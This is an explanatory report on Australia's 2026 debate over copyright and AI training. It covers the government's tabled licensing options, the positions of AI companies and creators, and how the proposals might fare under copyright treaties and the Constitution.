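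Ministers weighed these arguments differently. Unnamed senior Labor sources told Guardian Australia that Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the two ministers who had welcomed the April memorandum, were the most enthusiastic about attracting AI investment. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland and Burke were determined to protect creators. The sources said the split had delayed a decision. Guardian Australia also understood that the government had been hearing that AI companies considered copyright law a "main barrier" to investing in training. In public, the government continued to say it preferred that technology firms and creators negotiate deals.

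Data centres had also become controversial for other reasons. The Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who was chairing a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, wanted a moratorium on building the largest ones until the government had settled rules on energy, water and environmental impact. The Australian Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026) gives her response to reports that Anthropic planned to secure 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Australia.

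### Albanese's speech of 15 July

Albanese addressed both disputes at the University of Sydney on 15 July. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". He said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, including control of "the price and value of their work". He called anything less theft and said the law would spell this out.

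Albanese's speech promised artists control but did not mention permission or consent. Control could mean that a company has to ask before it copies anything, but a government could also describe an opt-out as control. His words about price were more specific. Taken literally, they ruled out letting a tribunal set the price, as it can under a statutory licence, or having companies pay an agreed sum into a fund, because artists would not control the price in either case. But *AI in Australia's interests*, the government media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton that day, promised artists control without mentioning price.

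Albanese also wanted the investment. He said Australia could be "much more than a data warehouse" for AI products made overseas, and that he wanted more Australian and global firms to develop AI in the country. He argued that no country had yet given artists enough control over training, and that Australia could best protect them by being involved in AI. He did not explain how a company would train a model in Australia if every artist could set their own price.

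He was more specific about administration and infrastructure. An Office of AI opened that day in his own department to coordinate policy across the government. New Australian Standards for AI would make the March expectations for large data centres mandatory. Operators would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and pay their full share of grid connection costs
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out
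- minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure

Albanese aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Two days after the speech, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) noted that copyright reform was still unresolved.

Creators' groups welcomed the speech and interpreted it in the strictest way. Jenke (2026), in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, quotes Ormston's view that companies must now seek permission and pay. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, took the speech to mean that artists would decide what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company". In ARIA's view, control over price and terms makes a commercial licensing market possible. Herd pointed to deals in music, journalism and publishing around the world and told AI companies to get on with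 licensing in Australia.

Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors was also pleased. But in AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026), she complained that AI companies were still lobbying in Canberra, "using data centre investment as leverage", instead of negotiating with creators.

### The companies state their terms

In September, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told The Australian that the company could not build a training centre in Australia under existing copyright law. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reports that she called copyright a "gating problem". OpenAI would not discuss a training centre's energy needs until the copyright problem was solved.

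Eleven months earlier, her colleague Chris Lehane had committed to working with the government on AI infrastructure whether or not it loosened copyright law, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia*. OpenAI may have hardened its position since then, or it may have been willing all along to run its models in Australia but not to train them there, since Lehane was speaking about infrastructure in general and O'Leary about training. In 2025 OpenAI had signed up as a major customer of a planned Australian data centre.

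Ormston rejected O'Leary's condition. Information Age quotes him accusing AI companies of using their scale to pressure governments, "one country at a time", into removing the obligation to pay. He said he wanted AI training to take place in Australia, provided it was properly licensed: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

That same week, Pocock tabled the government's confidential proposals for allowing training by default, and news broke of Anthropic's first long-term lease in Australia. The Queenslander's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) places the data centre more than 200 kilometres west of Brisbane. The Singaporean developer Zerra DC had proposed a A$32 billion hub, but Anthropic would lease only part of it, so that figure is not the size of Anthropic's investment. The local council had not yet approved the project.

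Information Age reported that Anthropic would probably use the site to run Claude, and would not train models there unless copyright law changed. Anthropic was therefore willing to commit to Australia before any reform. The lease is still consistent with the Treasury note, in which the condition applied to developing models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made submissions to Parliament's new Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Both houses had agreed to set up the committee on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic push Australia for ‘conditional’ AI training approval* (2026), which quotes from both submissions, Anthropic acknowledged the government's position and suggested "a narrow form of conditional approval" for training as an alternative. The company said it would consider conditions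 meant to benefit Australian creators, including a requirement to invest.

Anthropic itself described a trade much like the one in the July press reports, which makes those reports easier to believe. Its description does not confirm the A$50 billion or the A$350 million, and a condition to support creators would not have to be a fund.

OpenAI asked for "a balanced copyright framework that allows models to learn from publicly available information", with opportunities for rights holders to collaborate. This request looks broader than Anthropic's, because "publicly available" can describe almost anything on the open web.

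APRA AMCOS alleged in its submission to the committee that no major AI platform had sought a licence in Australia in four years, and said the companies needed to explain why. In its response to OpenAI, it said there had been "not one phone call". Anthropic and OpenAI do not deny this in the published quotations from their submissions. The "long tail" argument partly explains it, because a company that licensed APRA AMCOS's songs would still be exposed to claims from everyone else whose work was in its training data. But the argument does not explain why nobody asked the society for a price, since a music licence would at least have removed one large group of possible claimants.

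Despite the charge, AI companies were signing deals to pay for content overseas, and Herd based the case for licensing on those deals. They may have seen less reason to buy licences in Australia, where few of them train models.

Professor Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, thought AI companies wanted a precedent they could use elsewhere more than they wanted a training centre, because other countries had followed Australia's lead on digital laws before. He called Australia "quite a cheap place to lobby for change". The Liberal frontbencher James Paterson warned that Australia could lose the national security benefits of hosting training centres if it moved too slowly. Walsh saw "absolutely no benefit" to security in letting an overseas company train its models there.

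Writers were still waiting for the protection Albanese had promised. Jennifer Mills, chair of the Australian Society of Authors, said that writers earn an average of A$18,000 a year from their work and that "we're not there yet". In November, Parliament gave the society's allies in music some encouragement. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomed the joint committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Albanese had also promised creators control, as had the government in its tabled proposals, which relied on an opt-out.

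## The two Australian licensing options of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, David Pocock tabled screenshots in the Senate of proposals titled "AI on Australian Terms" (tabled document 17995). The proposals were consultation material, not a bill, and described two ways for an AI company to train lawfully on Australian work without asking every owner. Information Age reported that under both options, owners who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

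Tim Ayres, the industry minister, had already said the government was stepping in because "it's a stalemate if there's not leadership from government". *No free pass for AI*, a note by the law firm Hamilton Locke on Albanese's July speech, quotes him and lists the three licensing models from the 2025 consultation paper as still under consideration. The September document offered two options, neither of which would require a company to get permission for every work.

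Three invented parties show how the options would work: an independent record label in Melbourne; Lena Marsh, a freelance photographer in Cairns; and a nine-person AI firm in Adelaide. The firm's software makes short advertisements for cafés and tour operators by setting pictures to music, so it needs to train on both. All thresholds and fees in these examples are hypothetical.

### Training by default after enough deals

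Under the first option, an AI company makes financial deals with rights companies, such as publishers and record labels. Once it has enough deals, it may train on any Australian material that the owner has not protected, including work by people who have not signed any agreement.

Rights holders' bargaining power depends on how many deals the law requires. Suppose it requires five, and twelve Australian rights companies are big enough to count. A large developer can negotiate with all twelve and sign the five that ask for least. If the Melbourne label is one of the twelve, it knows that the developer can manage without it and may use its unprotected recordings anyway after the fifth deal. Its safest course is to sign early at a low price. If the law required all twelve deals, any one company could block the developer and hold out for a large payment. A higher threshold therefore shifts bargaining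 power from AI companies to the owners of large catalogues.

The label would still have something to sell under a low threshold. AI companies' deals with HarperCollins and the Associated Press, for example, involve content behind technical barriers, according to The Strategist. If the government did not let developers bypass such barriers, the label could charge for studio-quality files and accurate credits that crawlers cannot reach, but would find it much harder to charge for recordings that anyone can download from the open web.

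Marsh has much less to bargain with because no developer needs her signature to reach five. Developers could train on her unprotected photographs and pay her nothing, unless an image library that sells her pictures signs a deal and gives her a share.

The Adelaide firm might not be able to afford the deals. At a hypothetical A$200,000 each, five would cost A$1 million before it trained anything, a sum OpenAI could easily afford. The firm might do better under the existing law, buying the few thousand photographs and tracks it needs from willing sellers. Parliament could set a lower threshold for small developers, but then a firm of nine people could gain access to the whole country's unprotected work with one or two cheap deals. A large developer might buy such a firm to get that access.

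### Licensing a whole industry

The second option is a form of extended collective licensing, in which the company gets access to works through the organisations and collecting societies that represent each industry. A society gives the company access to music or text, for example, including work by people in that industry who never joined the society.

The obvious society for Marsh is Copyright Agency, which handles text and images. It has begun licensing AI uses for its members, and planned to let businesses put more of their content into AI prompts from mid-2026. Those licences require members' authorisation, whereas the second option would also cover photographers who had never authorised anything.

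Suppose developers together paid A$10 million a year for pictures, and the society divided it equally among 50,000 photographers and illustrators. Each would receive A$200, less the society's costs. Marsh would be better off than under the first option if the society could find her. Paying by use would be fairer, but the society could do that only if developers disclosed which pictures they had trained on.

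Photographers would also gain some bargaining power as a group. A society that is free to refuse can withhold an entire industry's work until a developer offers a reasonable price. It would lose much of that power if a tribunal could impose a licence when talks failed, because the scheme would then work like a statutory licence.

Some evidence of demand for collective help predates the September document. Screenrights (2025) surveyed its members for the government's earlier consultation. Among those open to licensing AI developers, it found a clear gap between their willingness and the resources or ability they thought they had. This is good evidence that smaller owners want someone to negotiate for them, but weaker evidence for including everyone by default, because a society could help only those who asked. Screenrights would be a natural candidate to run such a scheme for the screen industry.

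The label's position is more complicated because a recorded song normally has two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. APRA AMCOS represents songwriters and music publishers, but the label owns its recordings, so a developer with an APRA AMCOS licence would still need rights to them. The label might also want to negotiate for itself. Screenrights says extended licensing can operate alongside voluntary deals, so the label could sign its own contracts and keep its catalogue out of the collective licence, if the government made leaving easy enough.

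The Adelaide firm could gain the most, provided the licences are priced to suit a small business. A few licences might cover all the music and pictures it needs and protect it from claims by copyright owners it had never heard of.

Larger developers might still find the second option inadequate. It depends on each industry having an organisation to represent owners, and nobody represents the hotel owner who wrote her own web page or the traveller who posted a review. In April, Anthropic raised concerns about this "long tail" of owners. The first option would let a company use all of these owners' unprotected Australian material once it had made its deals, while the second would not clearly cover that material.

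### What counts as digital protection

Creators' control over their work would depend on what the government means by "digitally protect". It could mean adding a notice, such as a robots.txt file on a website or a tag inside an image file. A notice costs little, but it works only if crawlers obey it or the law penalises developers whose crawlers don't. It could also mean putting up a barrier, such as a password or paywall, which is harder to ignore. Marsh could lock her portfolio behind one, but the magazine editors who hire her would no longer come across her pictures.

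The government could also set up a register for developers to check before training. The organisations that signed the News/Media Alliance letter in October objected to this too, calling registries "burdensome" and robots.txt "unworkable". They argued that the European Union's experience showed opt-outs did not work.

Marsh's photographs also appear on the sites of hotels, tour operators and a regional newspaper, where she cannot edit the robots.txt file. If protection applies only to a particular website, developers can still use a picture that is protected everywhere else if one client fails to protect it. Protecting the picture wherever it appears would avoid this, but developers would need some way to recognise it.

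The label's recordings are easier to identify than photographs. Commercial recordings usually have identifying codes, and software can match a recording from a few seconds of sound. Photographs often lose their embedded credits when someone uploads them or a developer cleans the data. A register could therefore work well for record companies but badly for photographers.

Some artists in Grayndler, Albanese's Sydney electorate, have raised concerns about the opt-out, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

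### The disputed fund

By October, opponents were describing a proposed "safe harbor", meaning protection from liability, that did not appear in Information Age's account. In its letter of 19 October, the News/Media Alliance said it would cover developers that either donated to a funding pool or reached a set number of deals. The letter listed extended collective licensing separately. On 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition instead named statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and "licensing quotas", and referred to a "fund" for Australians harmed by the new rules.

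The dates suggest that the government did not change its proposals during those weeks. The October letter's source for the pool is an ABC report of 16 September, the day after Pocock tabled the document that the November letter cites. Most likely, paying into a fund was another way to meet the condition in the first option, and Information Age described only the deals. But reporters may instead have combined the document with the fund that AI companies had reportedly offered in July.

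If a company could pay into a fund instead of making deals, it would not need any rights holder's agreement. The label would lose even its chance at one of the five deals. Marsh might do better, since a fund could include her. The Adelaide firm could probably afford a contribution based on its revenue. At a hypothetical 1% of A$2 million in annual sales, it would pay A$20,000 a year rather than A$1 million for five deals.

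A fund's managers would also have to decide what the payments were for. Good Ancestors' proposal would make the fund cheaper to run because nobody would have to match payments to the contents of a dataset. But Marsh's payment would no longer depend on how much developers used her work.

### Details a bill would have to settle

The copyright scholar Rita Matulionyte asked what the legislation would look like in the title of a September post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, which the News/Media Alliance letter cites. The descriptions of the two options leave much of that question open:

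- A threshold counted in deals does not guarantee a decent price. Unless the law sets a minimum, a developer could meet the hypothetical threshold of five with five token agreements. If the law does set one, ministers or a tribunal will have started fixing prices for a market that was supposed to negotiate them.
- It is unclear whether a company that joined the scheme would also escape claims over past training. Such a release could be valuable to the company, and the label would want to be paid for it separately, though it could not cover copying done in the United States.
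- The first option refers to Australian material, but developers train on work from all over the world, and Australian law would apply to any of it that they copied in Sydney. A scheme limited to Australian works would leave them exposed to claims over most of their training data. A scheme that included foreign works would require photographers in Canada to find out about an Australian opt-out and use it.
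- Marsh could not easily tell whether a developer had ignored her protection unless it disclosed its training data. If she did catch one, she would need to know whether the company could lose its right to train or whether she would simply have to sue.
- Creators would need time to protect existing work before the scheme began. A photographer with 30,000 old pictures online could not do it in a week.

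How the scheme treats foreign works may matter most to AI companies. Permission to use only Australian material would not give Anthropic or OpenAI the certainty they want, however cheap it was. But extending the scheme to foreign works would bring in copyright owners who have no say in Australian law and whose governments may object.

### An exception with an opt-out attached

Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposals "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and said this was "precisely" what the government had ruled out. Pocock told the Senate, "It flips the protection on copyright." The organisations behind the October letter also saw the proposals as effectively a broad exception.

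Cash's description fits the first option well. Once a developer had paid for its deals with others, it could copy Marsh's unprotected photographs for training without asking or paying her, just as it could under a text and data mining exception. Those payments distinguish the proposal from the unpaid exception that Rowland described in 2025. But Rowland's refusal covered all text and data mining exceptions, and requiring a company to pay others to qualify for one does not make it a licence from Marsh.

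The second option looks more like licensing, because a society could negotiate the terms and people outside it might be paid. Thomson Reuters notes that European countries, and to some extent the United Kingdom, already use extended collective licences, but that an owner's right to withdraw consent raises difficult questions. The option resembles an exception mainly because a developer could treat Marsh's silence as permission.

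Labor told its critics that it was still consulting and wanted creatives to have both control and compensation. The second option could pay almost every professional creator something, while the first guarantees money only to those who sign. How much control creators get depends largely on the form of protection. Marsh would have real control over the use of a photograph in Australian training if an opt-out followed it across the internet and developers had to obey it, but very little if she had only a robots.txt file on her own website.

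Neither option would give artists the control over the price of their work that Albanese promised in July. Under the first, an artist could block the use of her work but could not make a developer pay her price. Under the second, a collecting society would set the price for her. AdNews had interpreted the July pledge as one to stop AI companies using creative work without "consent, compensation or credit". Neither option requires consent from people who do nothing, and the published descriptions don't mention credit.

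Even so, the options might leave some creators better off than they are now. Marsh's existing right to refuse does not apply to training in the United States, and nobody is offering to pay her. A modest payment and an enforceable Australian opt-out may help her more than a right she can rarely use.

But this argument is much stronger for the second option, since she may earn nothing under the first. It also depends on AI companies moving some training to Australia. If they used the new rules but kept training in the United States, an Australian opt-out would not protect her pictures there.

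### Opposition at home and overseas

The October letter had more than 60 signatories, including news publishers, record companies, photographers' associations and collecting societies. Most were from overseas, though the Australian Independent Record Labels Association and Country Press Australia also signed. They warned that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement worldwide", where developers bring in works from everywhere, train models under the Australian scheme and sell them abroad. They also argued that the proposals would breach several treaties.

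The Digital Creators Coalition predicted in November that models trained under such a scheme could not be exported to important markets such as the European Union and the United States, because they would infringe copyright there. This conflicts with the warning about laundering. Developers would gain little by training models in Australia if foreign courts kept them out, so Australia would presumably become a haven only if those courts let the models in. The coalition's prediction is also legally uncertain, since a finished model may contain very little of any particular work.

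The coalition denied that there was any market failure to fix, and said Australia should let licensing develop. Many licensing deals overseas support this view. The Australian evidence is less helpful to rights holders, because Ayres could cite APRA AMCOS's complaint that no major platform has asked for a licence as proof of a stalemate. But if the companies are refusing to negotiate, that is a reason to enforce the existing law more strictly rather than weaken it.

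The November letter also described the Productivity Commission's three years of monitoring as a delay before an AI exception, but the Commission had not promised an exception.

On 28 October, six weeks after the tabled document, the University of New South Wales published *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026). It presented a possible alternative, a framework intended to improve creators' position while accepting that AI is here to stay. At the time, most of the public argument was about whether to change copyright law at all.

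In November, Rod Sims, a former chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, urged the government to reconsider. He called for licensing negotiations or court intervention and warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Sims has dealt with large technology companies that would not negotiate, which gives his view some weight. He led the commission when it developed Australia's news media bargaining code, which pressed Google and Facebook to pay publishers for news. But those companies were dealing with a limited number of news businesses. Similar negotiations could help the Melbourne label much more than they could help Marsh, unless a society negotiated for her.

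That month, The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026) reported a warning from the musician Paul Dempsey, of the band Something for Kate, that Australia could become a "laundering haven" for AI. The comparison is reasonable if the scheme covers foreign works, but a developer could not use a scheme limited to Australian works to clear a worldwide collection.

APRA AMCOS launched a public campaign called "Not theirs to take". The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) lists the Australian Society of Authors, ARIA and The Guardian among its supporters. The campaign asks people to sign a petition, write to their local member of Parliament and answer a poll about how much say creators should have over their work. The Guardian's support matters because its journalists have also broken or relayed much of the news about the government's plans,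 and as a publisher it has its own interest in selling licences.

The campaign soon drew attention overseas. *A Global Phenomenon Part II* (Kim, 2026) presented the Australian dispute to readers of the American Copyright Alliance as the latest in a series of protests by creators in different countries.

### The committee's report and the timetable

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence released its final report on 24 November. It made more than 40 recommendations, ranging from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In October, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that the government had been accused of vetting the inquiry's earlier letter of recommendations, and that one senator was worried about interference.

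The committee backed finding a new way to compensate Australian artists whose work AI companies use for training. The Coalition, the main opposition grouping, supported the change, while the music industry still opposed any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).

This looks like a shift from September, when Cash wanted the government to enforce existing law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. The two positions may still be compatible, because a new way to compensate artists could be a collective licence that they choose to join, without the opt-out that Cash criticised. The Coalition's support for paying artists therefore does not necessarily mean that it supports either September option.

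Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so the Coalition's votes could decide the outcome. Both Pocock and the Greens had attacked the September proposals. Sarah Hanson-Young, the Greens' arts spokesperson, accused the government of "secretly consulting on how to appease big tech companies". If the Coalition agreed to a bill, Labor could pass it without Pocock or the Greens.

APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding on creators' control, but the government can cite the same report to support a new payment scheme. In *AI is learning from creators’ work*, Bansal (2026) notes that a major plaintiff law firm is also exploring a class action, but thinks neither the lawsuit nor the committee has yet answered the hard question of who gets paid and who gets asked. The committee's support for compensation would be consistent with paying Marsh after a developer had used her photographs, while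 its finding on control better supports her case for being asked first.

Hamilton Locke expects draft legislation in early 2027. That date is more certain for the data-centre standards than for copyright, because Albanese gave it for the standards in July, though he still needed the states and territories to agree to them. Rowland's copyright consultation ran separately. By early December the government had not published a copyright bill or publicly committed to either of the September options. If ministers put the copyright changes in the same bill as the data-centre standards, senators who want the limits on power and water use will have to decide whether to accept the training rules as well.

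## Whether the options fit Australia's treaties and Constitution

Creators' groups say both September options would breach several treaties. Australasian Lawyer reports that Rod Sims also thinks overseas rights holders could challenge the options under the Constitution. A constitutional challenge is the more direct threat because a single photographer or record label can bring one, and the High Court can strike down an Act of Parliament that breaches the Constitution. Only governments can enforce the treaties, and Australian courts do not strike down an Act for breaching a treaty.

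The treaties also protect foreign authors much better than Australian ones. The Berne Convention and TRIPS require each country to protect authors from other member countries, but leave it largely free to treat its own authors as it likes. The United States, for example, generally requires American authors to register a work before suing over it there, but does not require this of foreign authors. If Australia's conditional exception covered only Australian works, most of the treaty objections would no longer apply. A scheme that also covered foreign works, as AI companies would want, would have to satisfy the treaties in full.

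### The three-step test and the American bars

In 1998 the US Congress let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying songwriters. A bar or restaurant smaller than 3,750 square feet qualified whatever equipment it used, and a larger one could play the radio through up to six loudspeakers. The European Communities complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel report, *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2000), is still the main precedent on how the three-step test applies to copyright.

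The panel treated the three conditions as separate, so an exception that fails any one of them fails the test. It decided that "certain special cases" must be clearly defined and narrow, but do not need a worthy purpose. About 70% of bars and restaurants and 45% of shops could avoid paying under the exemption, which the panel found far too many for a special case. The exemption also failed the other two conditions. A much narrower exemption for businesses with an ordinary home radio or television passed the test.

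Parliament could define a conditional exception clearly by fixing the number of deals required, but would struggle to make it narrow, because it would cover every unprotected book, song and photograph, far more than the music on a bar's radio. The government could respond that few companies would qualify and that they could copy only for training. The panel did accept that a "case" can depend on who benefits.

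The condition about normal exploitation is a bigger problem. The panel asked whether the free use competed with the ways owners ordinarily make money from the right, and whether it cost them significant income. It counted markets that were likely to become important as well as existing ones. Publishers and record labels already sell training licences, and under the first Australian option a developer would have to buy some to qualify. The government would struggle to argue that selling these licences is abnormal, because its own scheme would depend on them. The conflict is much weaker for works that nobody would pay to license, such as a traveller's hotel review.

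Paying owners makes the harm to them less unreasonable, but it does not remove a conflict with normal exploitation. The report of the 1967 Stockholm conference, which wrote the test into Berne, used photocopying as an example. It suggested that businesses might make a rather large number of copies if they paid the author fairly, but that a very large number would conflict with normal exploitation. A fund that paid Lena Marsh, the hypothetical Cairns photographer, would therefore answer only part of the objection.

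The government would have some good replies:

- The American case concerned playing music in public, not copying it, and the panel itself was cautious about carrying an interpretation from one right to another.
- The WIPO Copyright Treaty repeats the test, but its signatories agreed that countries may devise new exceptions suited to digital networks.
- Christophe Geiger, Jonathan Griffiths and Reto Hilty argued in their 2008 declaration on the three-step test that judges should weigh the conditions together, so that trouble with one need not be fatal.
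- No WTO panel has ruled against the exceptions that the European Union, Japan and Singapore already have.

Even so, a conditional exception that covered foreign books, news and recordings could easily fail. An exception for web pages that nobody licenses would be much safer, if the government could separate those pages from the rest.

Extended collective licensing has a better chance. Its supporters can argue that it is not an exception, because an owner who can withdraw still has an exclusive right. The European Union's 2001 copyright directive mentions these licences as a way of managing rights. The argument depends on whether owners know their works are covered and how easily they can withdraw them. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a French scheme that let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The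 court would not treat silence as consent when nobody had made sure that authors knew about the scheme.

The EU has since authorised extended licences by statute, but only in well-defined areas where asking each owner is usually impractical, and owners must be able to withdraw easily at any time. Those limits do not bind Australia, but they suggest what a defensible scheme would look like. Freelance photographs fit the limits fairly well, but recorded music fits badly because a developer can identify the large labels and negotiate with them.

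If a tribunal could impose the licence on an unwilling society, it would become a statutory licence and have to pass the three-step test. Berne allows compulsory licences for broadcasting and retransmission, provided authors receive equitable payment, but it has no such general rule for copying. Australia took part in the bars case as a third party, and the European Communities relied on Australia's argument that free use of broadcast music was not allowed. The panel disagreed and held that minor exceptions can allow use without payment, which would help a government defend unpaid training.

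### Digital protection as a formality

Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Countries once made authors register a work, deposit a copy or print a copyright notice, and an author who forgot could lose the right. A photographer who must tag every file or join a register to stop AI companies copying her work faces a similar demand. The News/Media Alliance letter claimed a breach of Berne in general but did not cite this article.

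Supporters of opt-outs usually reply that the European Union has had an opt-out exception since 2019. This shows only that many governments think opt-outs are lawful, since no international tribunal has tested them. The Berne Convention also contains an opt-out, in Article 10bis, which lets countries allow newspapers to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the author has expressly reserved the right. But the member countries negotiated that specific exception, and it does not show that a country may create a much larger one.

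The objection that an opt-out is a formality adds little to the three-step test. If Australia could lawfully allow free training without an opt-out, adding one would only improve authors' position. If free training would pass the test only with an opt-out, authors would have to take a formal step to keep a right that the Berne Convention guarantees without formalities.

Requiring foreign photographers to list each work on a government register would look much more like the formalities that the Berne Convention abolished than requiring a password, which an owner might use anyway.

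### A fund for Australians only

The Digital Creators Coalition says the proposals raise serious concerns under the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement, including its rules on copyright exceptions and freedom of contract. The agreement has its own version of the three-step test, so much of this objection repeats the WTO argument. The contract argument is weaker, because the agreement requires Australia to let owners transfer their rights freely, and Marsh could still sell hers under either option, though she would find fewer buyers.

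National treatment is a more serious problem. This principle, which appears in Berne, TRIPS and the American agreement, requires a country to treat foreign rights holders at least as well as its own. The coalition says a fund for Australians harmed by the new rules would violate it. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), which 22 publishers, broadcasters and rights organisations signed on 14 July, said that paying only Australians would breach "every copyright treaty and free trade agreement" that Australia had joined. The letter objected to the AI sector's idea of a training permit with a public benefit fund, and Pocock tabled the government's options two months later.

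They are probably right if the fund pays people for the use of their copyright. An American novelist whose book a company copied in Sydney would lose the same right as an Australian novelist but, unlike the Australian, would not be paid. The government could instead describe the fund as arts support. Australia's Public Lending Right pays only Australian authors and publishers, but it covers library lending, which Berne does not protect as it does copying. The Good Ancestors plan is easier to defend as arts support because it keeps the fund separate from the permit fee. A trade panel might still ask why the fund appeared at the same time as the exception.

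Opening the fund to foreign creators would solve the legal problem but leave less money for Australians. If the fund held the reported A$350 million and paid creators according to how much their work was used, and nine-tenths of the training material was foreign, Australian creators would share A$35 million. The government has not published eligibility rules, so it could still open the fund to foreign creators or limit it to Australians.

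### Who could complain and what would follow

Governments rarely litigate over copyright. In *米国の著作権法 110 条(5)*, a Japanese commentary on the bars case, Masato Dogauchi explains that Berne sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, and that no international tribunal had interpreted the convention before that case. The WTO could interpret it because TRIPS requires WTO members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of Berne, as Grossman and Mavroidis also explain in *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act*. The copyright scholar Dinwoodie saw benefits in this route but thought activist panels could reduce each country's freedom to make its own copyright law.

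Arbitrators in the bars case valued the European loss at about €1.2 million a year, and the United States paid US$3.3 million to cover three years, which is too little to deter many governments. The United States did not repeal the exemption and was still filing progress reports 21 years after the ruling, including the WTO document *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2021). But the losses from AI training could be far larger, and if the losing country doesn't change its law, the winner can seek permission to retaliate against its trade.

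The European Union and the United States are the most likely to complain, but both would hesitate. A European complaint about an Australian opt-out would invite questions about the EU's own. The US government would have to choose between its AI companies, which want Australia to change its law, and its film studios. Under its free trade agreement with Australia, the United States could ask for a panel to hear the dispute. If Australia lost, it could keep the law and pay an annual sum instead. The agreement gives American companies no right to sue Australia directly. It still matters politically in Australia, where Parliament added 20 years to copyright terms when it implemented the agreement.

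### Acquiring property on "just terms"

Section 51(xxxi) of the Constitution lets Parliament make laws for the "acquisition of property on just terms from any State or person". A "person" includes a foreign company that owns Australian copyright, and the just-terms requirement can apply even when a private company gains the property rather than the government. The Digital Creators Coalition calls the proposals "tantamount to the expropriation of creative works". To win in court, though, a rights holder would have to show that someone had acquired property and that the terms were unfair. Three High Court cases give some indication of how a court might rule.

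The oldest case, *Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth* (1993), concerned home taping. In 1989 Parliament allowed people to copy recordings onto blank tapes at home and made tape sellers pay a levy, which a collecting society would pass on to copyright owners. The court held by four to three that the levy was a tax. It was invalid because Parliament had put it in a copyright law, and the Constitution requires a law imposing a tax to deal only with taxation. The majority did not think that allowing home taping acquired the record companies' property, because the public had gained only a general freedom to copy.

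Record companies challenged the caps on the fees radio stations pay for recordings in the High Court of Australia case *Phonographic Performance Company of Australia Limited v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012). Commercial stations never have to pay more than 1% of their gross earnings, and the cap for the ABC, the public broadcaster, is half a cent per head of population. The companies accepted the compulsory licence and asked the court to remove only the caps. The case concerned recordings made before May 1969 by the Beatles, Slim Dusty and others. The companies lost because the Copyright Act 1968 had ended the old copyrights and created new ones that were subject to the caps from the start, so the court did not decide whether the caps were fair.

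Later that year, in *JT International v Commonwealth*, tobacco companies argued that plain packaging had taken their trade marks. Six of the seven judges disagreed. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, the majority found that nobody had acquired a benefit in the nature of property. The companies could no longer print their logos on packets, but no one else had gained the use of them.

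The table applies the three cases to the main ways of paying creators.

| Design | Blank tapes (1993) | Radio fee caps (2012) | Plain packaging (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that companies pay into for the right to train | Less likely to be a tax if companies can choose whether to join | Helps the government with new works, whose copyright would begin with the limit attached | Less help to the government, because AI companies gain the use of the works |
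| Levy on supplying AI models | The closest match; Parliament should put the levy in a separate tax law | Little relevance unless an exception comes with the levy | Little relevance, since a levy alone takes no copyright |
| Statutory licence | Probably not a tax, since the company pays for works it uses | Does not save a low fee cap on works that already exist | Owners could argue that AI companies had acquired part of their right |

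The problem with the levy that Thomson Reuters lists among the policy options therefore has a known solution. The exception and the fund are harder to judge. The law firm Simpsons advised in *High Court clears the air on plain packaging laws* that any new copyright exception might face an argument about unjust terms. An AI company that trains on Marsh's photographs gains something of commercial value. If only companies that have met certain conditions may train on them, their position looks more like a licence than the freedom that everyone with a tape deck received.

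The government could answer that Marsh was free to protect her photographs by opting out, so nobody forced her to give up anything. The strength of that argument depends on how well the opt-out works. The government could also cite *Nintendo v Centronics* (1994), in which the High Court recognised that intellectual property laws by their nature adjust the rights of competing parties. Both arguments are reasonable, and a challenge to the conditional exception might well fail.

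If the court did find an acquisition, the government would have to defend the price as just terms. A statutory licence whose fees the Copyright Tribunal sets at a fair level would probably meet that test. A low cap written into the Act would be riskier for existing works, because the radio case left that question open. The conditional exception would give Marsh nothing unless she benefited from someone else's deal, and an Australians-only fund would give foreign owners nothing. Either would be hard to defend as just terms for the people it left out.

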